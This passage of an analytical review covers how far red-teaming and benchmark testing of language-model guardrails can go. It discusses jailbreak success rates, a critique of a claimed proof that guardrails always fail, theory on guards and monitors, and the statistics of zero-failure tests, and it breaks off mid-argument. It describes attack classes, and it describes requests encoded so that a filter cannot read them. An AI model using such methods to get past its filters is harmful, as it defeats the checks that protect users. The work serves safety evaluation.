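Suppose a model withstands role-play attacks in 90% of scenarios, false claims of authority in 80% and disguised text in 30%. If the score is the lowest rate among the classes tested, a test of the first two gives 80%, while the true figure is 30%. Adding a class to the test can lower the score but never raise it. The score matches the true figure only if the test includes the class the model handles worst, and the testers don't know beforehand which one that is.

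The inequality applies to the worst case. An ordinary attack success rate is an average over the techniques the testers used, so leaving out a class of attacks can raise or lower it. If every disguised-text attack on the model in the example had failed, adding that class would have lowered the average.

Even the model's lowest survival rate across all the attack classes can overstate how well it resists attacks. Suppose one technique breaks 20 scenarios out of 100 and a second breaks a different 20. The model survives in 80% of scenarios against each technique, but in only 60% against an attacker who can try both. Attackers can also combine techniques in a single message. Damianakis and Psounis report from earlier work that the typical injection in curated collections uses three techniques.

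The definition also assumes a best-effort attacker, which no real test has. In one cited result, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique. A perfect attacker would do at least as well with a free choice of techniques, so the unrestricted attacker must have underused this one. A test that allows a technique may therefore barely examine it.

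### Choices that limit the search beforehand

Red-team testers work from instructions written before the exercise begins. Feffer and colleagues (2026) took five sets of instructions from real exercises and had a language model rewrite each one for three areas of harm: physical harm, psychological harm and harm to a person's autonomy. They described each area at three levels of detail, from its general name to one specific harm within it, which gave 45 sets of instructions. An attacking model then produced 100 prompts from each set.

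Naming a harm more precisely did not reliably help the attacker. Overall, attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time with the most general description of the harm, 16.1% with the intermediate one and 17.3% with the most specific. For physical harm, the rate fell steadily from 14.6% to 12.5% as the instructions became more specific, while for psychological harm it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. On GLM-5.2, a well-guarded model, general instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time, while instructions that named a specific severe harm succeeded 5.3% of the time. A team that tested only for the specific harm that worried it most would have seen fewer failures than a team with a vaguer brief, though some of the vaguer team's failures may have been less serious.

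Changes in wording that left the target the same also affected the success rate. It was 21.7% when instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. It was slightly lower when instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they did not (18.7%), and lower for medium-length instructions than for short or long ones.

The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than the evidence on harm areas. Each of the five original sets either had examples or did not, so some other difference between the sets may explain the results. The four instruction properties together explained only about 6% of the variation between attacks, and adding the choice of target, harm area and original text raised this to about 10%. Instructions therefore only partly determine the results, but their effect is large enough that nobody can interpret a success rate without knowing what the testers were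 told to look for. The researchers want organisations to publish the instructions as part of the method.

A threat model is the set of harms, attacks and settings that a test takes into account. Gaikwad argues that the people who write threat models tend to include what they know, and that at present they mostly write in English, with American or British law and Western institutions in mind. He calls the difference between the population they write for and the population that uses the system the "threat-model coverage gap". In his view, testing more thoroughly against the existing threat model won't close this gap, because noticing a missing harm usually takes someone who knows the place where it occurs.

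Gaikwad takes his precedents from cryptography and medicine. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems by the security of their mathematics. In 1993, Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against bank cash machines and found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation, deployment mistakes and the exploitation of human procedures. Later in the decade, researchers showed that an attacker could recover a secret key by timing a computation or provoking hardware errors. According to Gaikwad, these attacks came from people with backgrounds in areas that the academic cryptographers had ruled out of scope.

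The US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials from 1977 to 1993, so the data on doses and side effects came mainly from men. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen in Black patients nearly three times as often as in white patients, a problem researchers had documented 15 years earlier.

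These cases make it plausible that an evaluation can be sound for the people it examined but uninformative about everyone else. Gaikwad's experiment supports only part of his argument. It shows that an English-only test missed failures in other languages. But all 75 requests came from an existing English-language list and a program translated them, so the experiment did not uncover any harm missing from the list. It also suggests that testing in more languages takes little effort, because once a person had decided to add five, the whole test ran on a laptop in about two hours.

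Gaikwad accepts that reports from users can reveal some of what the tests missed. In late 2023, other researchers had reported a 79% jailbreak rate with translated prompts on GPT-4, far above his 9.3%, and he thinks later safety training may explain the difference, although he tested a different model. But he argues that incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so developers are slow to learn of harms to people who don't appear in that news. One result that would prove him wrong, he says, would be an automated attacker that kept to an English-centred list of harms and still found local, non-Western harms as often as testers from those places do.

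### People against programs

In several comparisons, programs have found more failures than people have. Wei and colleagues allowed their program and a group of human experts the same number of queries to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to look for six kinds of failure, including data theft and misuse of tools. The program found 47 failures that the researchers counted as valid, compared with 12 for the experts, 18 for a set of fixed attack templates and 23 for an earlier automated method.

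The comparison covers only one model. The researchers' own detector, which was right 89% of the time, both guided the program's search and helped to score it, which may have favoured the program. Giving each side the same number of queries also doesn't equalise effort, since a program can send thousands of prompts while a person thinks about one. Still, Gaikwad cites similar results from three other studies and doesn't dispute them. He objects to the conclusion that human testers are dispensable, because all these comparisons test only for harms that people listed in advance.

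The instruction study is consistent with this. Its attacker was always a program, but the program's success rate still varied with what a person had written for it. Automated testers are probably better for working through a known list at scale, while people, especially those who differ from the developers, are more likely to notice what should be added to it. Gaikwad proposes separately measuring how efficiently a method searches a stated threat model and how quickly it finds uncatalogued kinds of harm. No study cited here has yet directly compared a human team with a program on the second measure.

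### Do failures cluster?

A defender of red-teaming can reply that testers don't need to cover the input space, because failures cluster and a skilled tester knows where to look. Red teams' results support part of this argument. If failures were isolated and scattered at random among 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts, no red team would have found one. Red teams find them regularly, often within hours, so failures must be fairly common near the kinds of prompts people think of trying.

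Measurements also suggest that successful attacks are unevenly distributed. In Conley and Chang's single-turn tests, the most effective procedure succeeded 37.5% of the time across the 15 models, while the tenth most effective was more than 14 percentage points lower and some others hardly ever worked. In Uchibeke's replays, 140 trials ended in a forbidden payment on the policy levels that restricted recipients. These trials came from only 24 of 790 contest sessions, with one session accounting for 67 trials and ten sessions for 90%. Damianakis and Psounis designed AUTOPI on the assumption that successful injections form regions, roughly one for each technique, and that small edits rarely cross the gaps between them. They describe this as a conjecture, and nobody has yet worked out how to define the regions.

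If failures cluster, red-teaming is much more productive than the size of the input space would suggest. One successful attack can lead testers to many related failures, and developers can try to fix the whole family of prompts at once. If skilled attackers work hard on a known cluster and find no failures, that is also evidence that few remain there.

But clustering also makes it easier to miss something. Suppose a smaller contest had consisted of 50 of Uchibeke's 790 sessions, chosen at random. It would have had about a 6% chance (50/790) of including the most productive session and about a 20% chance of missing all 24 successful sessions. If it had missed all 24, the organisers would have seen no successes, although the same weaknesses were there. Skilled testers should do better than a random draw, but they learned their skill from clusters that somebody had already found.

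Knowledge of old clusters doesn't always carry over to a new model either. Of the 2,809 attacks that Uchibeke replayed on those levels as full conversations, 73 succeeded against at least one of the 14 models, and none succeeded against more than five. Some families of attack did work widely in the Gray Swan competition, though. The difference may come from the task, since Uchibeke counted only payments to forbidden recipients in one simulated bank.

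So the reply defends red-teaming as a way of finding failures, which is what it does best. But it doesn't give a red team the equivalent of the adder engineer's reason to believe that the eight tested cases are the only ones. A red team that has searched every cluster it knows can't tell from its own results whether there is another. Whether anyone could prove that there must be another is a separate question.

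## Whether an undetected attack can be proved to exist

A red team may miss a jailbreak however long it searches. Vassilev (2026) claims to have proved, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, that at least one always remains to be found.

NIST announced the proof on 9 June 2026 in a press release that quoted Vassilev as saying "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". According to the release, there will always be a way to make an AI system disregard its rules, and an attacker only has to find it. The proof doesn't show attackers how to do so, and Vassilev recommends that developers respond with constant red-teaming, regular updates and plans for recovery. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* repeated the claim without questioning the proof.

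Vassilev (2025) first posted the article as a preprint, which he revised in April 2026 and which contains the full proof. The journal version may differ in detail. Its abstract omits the preprint's phrase about extending Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI, although NIST's release still presents the result that way. Its index terms still include "string length" and "context window", so the argument probably kept its form. The objections below apply to the preprint.

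### The policy, the blocked prompts and the checker

Vassilev begins with an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length. The organisation that runs it has a policy, Π, that separates acceptable from unacceptable prompts. Γ is the set of all prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". The system is aligned if it processes the acceptable prompts and blocks the rest, and secure if attackers cannot force it to do otherwise.

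He argues that Γ must be infinite. If it were finite, it would have a longest prompt. An attacker could put a harmless request about the weather in front of that prompt, followed by an instruction to ignore the request. The new prompt would be longer and just as objectionable, so the original could not have been the longest. The argument works only if the policy also blocks the padded prompt. For example, a policy that banned only ten exact sentences would block only ten prompts, a finite set.

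A checker, C, takes a statement T and a proposed proof p. It returns 1 if T is true and p is a proof that the checker can verify. Vassilev uses the word for guardrails of every kind, from filters on training data to approval steps for an agent's actions. His main theorem is that for any checker there is a truth T about the blocked prompts such that

C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p.

The checker can never confirm that truth. In Vassilev's example, a checker might have to confirm that a certain prompt x is adversarial and unacceptable under the policy. He concludes from the theorem that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

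### The argument from Gödel and Chaitin

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of mathematical rules that a computer could list, and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. Adding one of those statements as a new rule still leaves others unprovable. Gödel found a gap in what the rules can prove, although Vassilev describes in NIST's release the addition of new rules as a response to contradictions.

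Vassilev uses a version that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, which concerns the length of computer programs. A very short program can print the letter "a" a million times. A program that prints the results of a million coin tosses usually can't be much shorter than the list of results, because the results have no pattern. The length of the shortest program that outputs a string is called the string's Kolmogorov complexity.

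1. Choose a large number n. For each blocked prompt x, consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
2. This statement is true for infinitely many blocked prompts. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of n bits or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, while the supply of blocked prompts is infinite.
3. Write a program that searches through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs, in order of increasing length. As soon as the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some x, the program outputs that x and stops.
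4. The search program is short. Most of it stays the same whatever n is, and n itself takes up only about log₂ n bits. If the fixed part has 10,000 bits and n is 1,000,000, the whole program has about 10,020 bits.
5. Suppose the program stops and outputs x. The checker has then confirmed that no program of 1,000,000 bits or less can output x, but a program of 10,020 bits has just done so. A checker that accepts only true statements cannot have made this mistake.
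6. The search therefore never stops. The statement is true for infinitely many blocked prompts, and the checker cannot confirm it for any of them.

The phrase "the smallest positive whole number that cannot be described in under twenty words" creates a similar puzzle, since it describes that number in thirteen. Chaitin's argument is standard, and Vassilev's use of it is valid, provided that a program can list the blocked prompts. But his conclusion about jailbreaks doesn't follow from it.

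### Why the theorem does not yield a jailbreak

The statement that the checker cannot confirm is about the length of a program, not whether x breaks the policy. The proof already assumes that x breaks the policy.

Suppose an organisation's policy is to block every prompt that contains the word "bomb". Infinitely many prompts contain it, so Vassilev's theorem applies, and for large n no checker can confirm that any of these prompts needs a program longer than n bits. The policy would be a poor one, because people can ask about explosives in other words, but a filter of a few lines could enforce it without error even though the theorem holds.

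The proof does not depend on the policy. Vassilev then proves a broader theorem, about truths that an AI system cannot verify by reasoning, by applying the same argument to the set of all prompts instead of the set of blocked prompts.

Vassilev's definition of Γ is also a problem. A theorem about jailbreaks must define two sets, the prompts that the policy forbids and the prompts that the guardrails actually block, and show that some prompt is in the first but not the second. Vassilev defines only Γ, whose members are both unacceptable and blocked, so none of them can be a jailbreak. His search program even has to go through the members of Γ one by one, which presupposes a reliable way of recognising them.

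The claim in NIST's release is also false as worded. An operator could adopt the single rule "block every prompt", which is a finite set of guardrails that no attacker could get past. The system would be useless, so a correct theorem has to require that the guardrails let acceptable prompts through. Vassilev's definition of alignment contains this requirement, but his proof never uses it.

The preprint also gives an informal argument, which is a more convincing reason to expect jailbreaks. Vassilev lists ways in which attackers exploit ambiguity, including verse, role-play and a gradual change of subject. Guardrails have to judge intent from the wording, and there seem to be endless ways to disguise intent. The argument agrees with the experiments on style and earlier conversation, but it is a generalisation from experience and doesn't prove that every possible set of guardrails will fail.

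### Finite context windows

Real models accept only a limited amount of text, known as the context window. The window can hold a shelf of books, and Vassilev notes that nobody has the resources to try every prompt that fits. He gives a second theorem for these systems with the same conclusion, that for any checker there is a truth it cannot confirm.

This cannot be right for every checker. Only finitely many prompts fit in the window, so with unlimited resources someone could list them all with their correct verdicts, and the guardrail would only need to look up each prompt. A table could also hold every true statement about the program length of these prompts, since there are only finitely many. No one could ever build such tables, but only for lack of resources, whereas Vassilev presents the theorem as a limit that comes from information itself.

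In one of the two cases in Vassilev's proof, programs of n bits or less can output every blocked prompt, so the statement about program length is false for all those prompts. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker accepts no proof of the statement. But any good checker should reject a false statement, and the theorem requires a true one that the checker cannot confirm.

In the other case, at least one blocked prompt needs a program longer than n bits, and Vassilev runs the same search as before. The search produces a contradiction only if the search program, including its checker, is shorter than n bits. He could make n as large as he liked if prompts could be any length, but a finite context window limits n. This is because a program can always contain a prompt's text and print it, so no prompt needs a program much longer than itself.

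This is a serious obstacle for realistic guardrails. At Vassilev's average of four characters per token, a window of a million tokens holds four million characters, or 32 million bits at eight bits each. If the guardrail is a small language model that takes up one gigabyte, or 8 billion bits, the search program will be at least 250 times as long as the longest prompt, so no contradiction can arise. The argument works for guardrails that are small compared with the window, but even then the result is only about program length.

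Vassilev also observes that a finite policy has far fewer rules than there are potentially adversarial prompts. That alone does not prove that an undetected attack exists, because one rule can block any number of prompts, as the filter for "bomb" does.

### A friendly restatement

There seems to be no detailed published criticism of Vassilev's proof so far. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, names it as a key inspiration and offers a more careful version. Here x stands for a single interaction, consisting of an input, an output and a policy. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy, and K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Hasan proves that, for any sound formal verifier and any sufficiently large n, the verifier can prove no statement of the form

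P(x) and K(x) > n.

Hasan then concludes that no such verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a given complexity. This argument has the same gap as Vassilev's. The statement that an interaction is compliant and exceeds that complexity is unprovable because its second half is unprovable by itself, even though the first half may be easy to prove. One of Hasan's examples of a policy is a minimum stopping distance for a vehicle. If the record of an interaction includes the distance, a verifier can compare it with the minimum, however complicated the rest of the scene is. It can then certify every compliant case without finding out how complex the case is.

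### A theorem that requires usefulness

A different proof supports Vassilev's conclusion better. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, define a guard as a program that examines a prompt and the model's output, then blocks or passes the output. The policy is a set B of forbidden outputs. A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. A guard that blocks everything is sound but not permissive, so requiring exactness also requires the guard to be useful, a condition Vassilev's proof lacks.

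The main theorem applies to a model that can produce every finite string. For such a model, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, which means that some program can determine, for any output, whether the policy forbids it. That program can serve as the guard. Conversely, suppose somebody has an exact guard and wants to know whether the policy forbids a string w. They can search for a prompt and random settings that make the model produce w, then submit both to the guard. The search always ends because the model can produce every string. The guard's verdict then shows whether w is forbidden, so the policy is decidable.

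For many policies, no guard can determine in every case whether an output is forbidden. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. The same limit applies to a policy that forbids programs that delete the user's files. Someone could take any harmless calculation and add an instruction to delete the files once it finishes. The new program would delete the files only if the calculation stopped, so a guard that could always determine whether a program deletes files could also determine whether any calculation stops, which Turing showed to be impossible. Amer and colleagues prove a similar result for a policy that forbids all false statements of arithmetic and allows all true ones.

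If a policy is undecidable, every guard misjudges infinitely many outputs. If a guard made only finitely many mistakes, a programmer could add a list of corrections and have an exact guard, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. Any guard that passes all permitted outputs must therefore let infinitely many forbidden ones through, and no finite number of patches can fix this. Vassilev set out to show something close to this.

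This claim is still much narrower than the one in NIST's release. A ban on listed phrases is decidable, so an exact guard for it exists. If the model's outputs have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, so an exact guard exists for any policy, although it may be impractical to build. Amer and colleagues also consider monitors, which watch a program while it runs. A monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions if it can detect and stop every action. For example, it could block all payments to accounts that are not on an approved list. Vassilev counts such controls as guardrails, and this one is finite, useful and exact.

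An undecidable policy need not lead to frequent errors either, because the theorem counts outputs without weighting them by probability. Suppose a guard works from a finite set of outputs that accounts for more than 99.9999% of what the model produces. It passes the permitted outputs in this set and blocks everything else. No forbidden output gets through, and the probability that the guard blocks a permitted output is below one in a million. Amer and colleagues prove that such a guard exists for every policy. For an undecidable policy, though, no single procedure can construct the guard from every finite set, so the proof may not help an engineer much.

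### Results that rest on other assumptions

Wolf and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied the model itself instead of a guard around it. They proved, within their theoretical framework, that if a model has any non-zero probability of showing a behaviour, some prompts can trigger it, and the probability of triggering it increases with prompt length. They conclude that training that makes a behaviour rarer without removing it does not protect against adversarial prompts.

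A simplified calculation shows how length could have this effect. In it, the model behaves like a mixture of a polite speaker and a malicious one, and the odds of getting the malicious one start at one in a million. The attacker writes sentences that are twice as likely to occur in a conversation with the malicious speaker as with the polite one, so each sentence doubles the odds. After 20 sentences the odds are 10⁻⁶ × 2²⁰, or roughly even. If further training had reduced the starting odds to one in a billion, the attacker would have needed 30 sentences. A real model may not respond so regularly, and a separate filter might reject the conversation before it got that far.

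*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines semantic censorship, in which a filter judges a text by its meaning. Glukhov and colleagues show that this problem can be undecidable, and they argue that a model's ability to follow instructions makes semantic censorship of its outputs impossible. Amer and colleagues explain that part of the argument still holds when outputs have a maximum length, provided that the recipient can decode a disguised reply. A table of forbidden strings is then not enough, because an innocent-looking string may carry a forbidden message for someone who knows the code. Glukhov and colleagues also describe attacks that assemble a forbidden answer from several permitted ones, which a filter could miss if it judged each answer separately. They conclude that developers should treat censorship as a computer security problem and should not expect better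 language models to solve it.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines how much computation a filter needs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, it finds significant computational barriers to filtering both prompts and outputs. These assumptions hold that certain problems, such as reading an encrypted message without the key, would take any realistic computer far too long to solve. If an attacker can hide a request in a form that the model can decode but the filter cannot, the request will get through, even though a slower program could have judged it correctly.

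This result is probably the most relevant of these to a developer, because the difficulty remains even when the context window is finite. It depends on assumptions that cryptographers widely accept but have not proved. It also concerns safeguards that are separate from the model and have no access to its internal workings, which is why Ball and colleagues say that judgement cannot be separated from intelligence. The result does not imply that every filter on every existing model has this weakness.

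### Existence, discovery and detection

Where these theorems apply to attacks, most of them show that an attack exists, but not that an attacker can find it. Every message that a bank encrypts has a key that would unlock it, yet customers rely on encryption because a thief would take too long to find the key. Vassilev accepts this distinction and says developers should aim to make the search for new exploits cost more than attackers can afford.

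Amer and colleagues give a formula that keeps the two questions apart. Let α be the probability that a given use of the system comes from an adversary, σ the probability that this adversary then gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ the least damage that such an output does. The expected loss per use is at least

α × σ × λ.

If one use in 10,000 is hostile, the adversary's success rate σ is 5%, and each success costs at least $20,000, then the expected loss is at least 10 cents per use. A theorem about undecidable policies does not determine σ, which could be zero for a particular adversary even if the guard has flaws that someone else would find.

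Only experiments can show that attackers do find jailbreaks, and many have. In the Gray Swan competition, participants broke agents built on all 13 models. Even without a proof that an undetected attack exists, a clean red-team result does not prove that a model is safe, because an untested prompt may cause a failure.

The chance that attackers will find a jailbreak the red team missed depends on how hard it is to find and how long each group searches. Suppose both groups search in the same way, with a constant chance of success each hour, and a certain jailbreak takes 10,000 hours to find on average. A red team that spends 500 hours will miss it with probability e^(−500/10,000), or about 95%. Attackers who spend 50,000 hours between them will have a better than 99% chance of finding it. If the jailbreak took only 100 hours on average, the red team would have a better than 99% chance of finding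 it before release. If it took a billion hours, the attackers would almost certainly miss it too. The jailbreak exists in all three cases, so a developer who proved that it exists would still not know which case applies.

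## What follows when a test finds no failure

A clean result cannot show that a system has no jailbreak, but it can limit how common failures are. If a system has a harm rate of p and the testers draw n prompts independently, the chance that every reply is harmless is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To get an upper bound from this, statisticians look for the harm rate at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

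p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests that many researchers use, has 520 prompts. If a system responds harmlessly to all of them, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A system with a higher harm rate would pass less than one time in twenty.

For large n the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Doctors call this the rule of three. It is accurate enough for 520 prompts, where it gives 0.58%, but for ten prompts it gives 30% when the exact figure is 26%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule for samples above 30. They were writing for surgeons, some of whom had begun to report series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They took the rule from a 1983 article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand,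 *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in medical journals earlier, to 1975, and gives its origin as unknown.

A system with a harm rate below the 0.57% bound can still do a lot of harm. One with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 passes the 520-prompt test with probability 0.999⁵²⁰, or about 59%. The lower limit on the harm rate is zero whenever testers see no failure, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The clean result is consistent with a perfectly safe system and with one that fails about once every 200 prompts.

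The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound over many tests, though people often read it as the probability that the harm rate is below 0.57%. To put a probability on the harm rate itself, testers have to start with some belief about the rate and update it on the result. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all the information available to do this, partly because different ways of representing ignorance can lead to conflicting advice. For example, if every harm rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, the expected rate after 520 clean prompts is 1 in 522. Another standard choice, which gives more weight to very low and very high rates, makes it 1 in 1,042.

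Both approaches assume that the judge detects failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a "zero events" report to ask how thoroughly anyone looked, as well as how many patients took part and for how long. If a judge catches only half of all harmful replies, a clean result on 520 prompts bounds the failure rate at 1.15% instead of 0.57%. Some judges catch far fewer. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), one automated judge flagged 3 of 1,040 replies to an attack, but none of the 48 that the researchers had labelled successful. The judge was built to detect toxic language, and most of the successful replies gave harmful instructions politely. Because it missed all 48, the rule of three implies that it probably catches at most about 6% of such failures.

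### Common harms and rare ones

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a July 2026 preprint, Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs uses the same arithmetic to work out which claims a clean result can support. She wrote it partly in answer to people who have concluded that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. She claims no new mathematics. She starts from the bound that Hanley and Lippman-Hand described and adds a way to calculate, before a test begins, what its result could establish.

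She compares two hypotheses. On one, the system has an elevated harm rate p. On the other, its rate is half that, because developers often claim to have halved a risk. A clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the elevated rate by

Λ₀ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

Suppose the two hypotheses look equally likely before the test. With 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 1 in 100, Λ₀ is about 0.07, so a clean result cuts the probability of the elevated rate from 50% to 7%. With the same 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 1 in 1,000, Λ₀ is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%, because even a system with the elevated rate would usually have passed.

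Kaur gives the number of clean, independent prompts that a test would need:

| What the clean result should achieve | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the elevated rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Let a system with this rate pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

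Each tenfold drop in the harm rate requires about ten times as many prompts. AdvBench has enough prompts for the first three rows at a harm rate of 1 in 100, but for none of them at 1 in 1,000. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, too few to meet even the weakest standard at 1 in 10,000.

Which row a developer needs depends on how harmful a wrong decision would be. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who starts with even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as harmful as delaying a safe one. That regulator should wait until the odds of the elevated rate fall to 1 in 100, the bottom row.

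She also proposes a point at which developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks. If nobody can afford more than 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds for harm rates below about 1 in 72,000. For harms that rare, she wants developers to rely on other evidence and say so. She doesn't claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because the true rates are mostly unmeasured. The limit of 100,000 prompts is her own assumption about budgets.

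The harm rates are also assumptions. In her simulations of how well existing test sets perform, Kaur assumed a rate of 1% for a leading model and rates of 8%, 2.5% and 0.3% for harms of high, medium and low frequency. She based these on published estimates, which she describes as sparse, and calls her choices "defensible rather than authoritative". The table doesn't depend on them because the reader supplies the harm rate, but a developer still has to know roughly which column applies.

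Comparing two models takes more prompts than testing one. If one model has a harm rate of 1% and another 0.5%, giving each of them 520 prompts would reveal the difference only 22.6% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,679 prompts per model. So a developer might have good evidence that a new model's harm rate is below 1% but very little evidence that it is safer than the old one.

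Kaur claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts, she finds that this happens at harm rates above about 1 in 750. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, for example, testers would expect about five failures in 520 prompts, and at half that rate between two and three. One failure fits the lower rate better, so it is evidence for that rate, though weaker evidence than no failures. The failure is still harmful. Kaur accepts that if the question is whether a system can produce some dangerous output at all, a reproduced failure is strong evidence and a clean result on rare events is almost none.

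### When prompts are not separate trials

Multiplying the chances of passing each prompt is correct only if the prompts are independent. Benchmark authors often write prompts in families, with several versions of one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse its siblings. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If each family has m members and ρ is the correlation between them, then

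design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

and the effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. With ten prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. If the members of a family always succeeded or failed together, the correlation would be 1 and there would really be only 52 trials.

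Putting 274 into the formula for the bound gives about 1.1%, nearly twice the original figure. Kaur warns that this is only a rough guide, because the design effect corrects the variance of an average and was not meant for counts of zero. She recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own harm rate, drawn from a common distribution. With the same family size and correlation, that model gives a bound of about 0.8%. The two corrections differ in size, but both raise the bound, so a clean result is weaker evidence when the prompts are related. Real attacks can be much more tightly grouped than this. In Uchibeke's replays, one session accounted for nearly half of the forbidden payments.

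Repeated replies to one prompt raise the same problem. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, which Anthropic published in July 2023. Of 328 held-out prompts, four produced a reply that a judge rated more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts that can produce a reply this harmful. But Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers of the card therefore cannot calculate the rate per reply, which would have been more useful because users receive replies.

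The problem is more extreme when an expert attacks a system by hand. She tries something, sees how the model responds and adjusts the next attempt, perhaps a hundred times. Her attempts depend on each other, and all of them are better or worse depending on her skill and her first ideas. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different tester, or with a different random starting point if the attacker is a program, and with no notes from the first.

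The upper bound depends heavily on whether each attempt or each expert counts as a trial. Suppose five experts each make 100 attempts and all fail. Counting attempts gives 500 trials and an upper bound of 0.6%, while counting experts gives five trials and a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. The first figure bounds the chance that a single attempt would succeed. The second bounds the chance that a new campaign by a similar expert would succeed, which is what somebody worried about attackers wants to know. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse her method in their own favour by counting attempts as trials.

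Developers can also make the calculation invalid by choosing which test to report. If they try ten versions of a system on 520 prompts and release one that passes, some of its success may be luck. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) addresses this problem for developers who pick one of N candidate instructions for a model that screens inputs. It divides the permitted error among the candidates. With ten versions, the permitted error for each falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the bound for the version that passes rises from 0.57% to about 1.0%. No such correction exists for a developer who repairs the failures and then runs the same prompts again, because the model may have learned to refuse only those prompts. Kaur wants independent bodies to keep fresh sets of prompts that developers cannot see.

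### When the test differs from real use

The bound applies to prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts. Users and attackers choose their prompts differently, so without some assumption linking their prompts to the test prompts, a test that finds no failure does not bound the harm rate in use.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a system fails on every prompt of one type and on no others. That type makes up 1 in 10,000 of the prompts that testers might draw, but 99% of those that users send. The system would pass a 520-prompt test about 95% of the time and then fail on almost every prompt that users send. Drawing a larger sample in the same way would be a very inefficient remedy, because the testers could learn far more from 520 prompts that users had sent.

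The assumption linking test results to use can be quite modest. If no type of prompt is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the harm rate in use is at most ten times the harm rate in the test, and the bound of 0.57% becomes 5.7%. But the factor of ten is hard to justify. People who use red-team results often seem to assume instead that hostile prompts are at least as likely as ordinary ones to cause a failure, so a system that handles hostile prompts will also handle ordinary ones. This is plausible for requests about weapons but less so for ordinary mistakes. In NIST's pilot, the meal planner did worse on a short script of direct requests than against red-teamers.

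Kaur tried to measure how much benchmark prompts differ from real ones by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. She scored similarity in two ways, by the words that prompts share and with a neural network that places texts of similar meaning close together. By both measures, benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other (0.18 and 0.19) as to the real queries (0.057 and 0.055). The two benchmarks also differed from each other about as much as either did from real use, so a developer can't learn what real use is like by testing on both.

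Lists of harmful requests unsurprisingly look unlike everyday questions. The comparison doesn't show whether they look like real attacks, which matters more. Attackers' prompts are part of what a deployed system receives, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them. She would rather researchers built one than enlarged the existing benchmarks. Distance in wording is also only a rough sign of trouble, because two prompts can look very different and still get equally safe answers.

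### The case for a skilled red team

The arithmetic so far counts expert attacks as if they were random prompts, which makes a few weeks of expert work look almost worthless next to a large automated test. A good red team finds weaknesses that random prompts would miss, so its failure to find one should count for more.

Kaur's formula allows for this. Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign breaks an unsafe system, and q₀ the probability that it breaks an acceptable one. A clean campaign multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by

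(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

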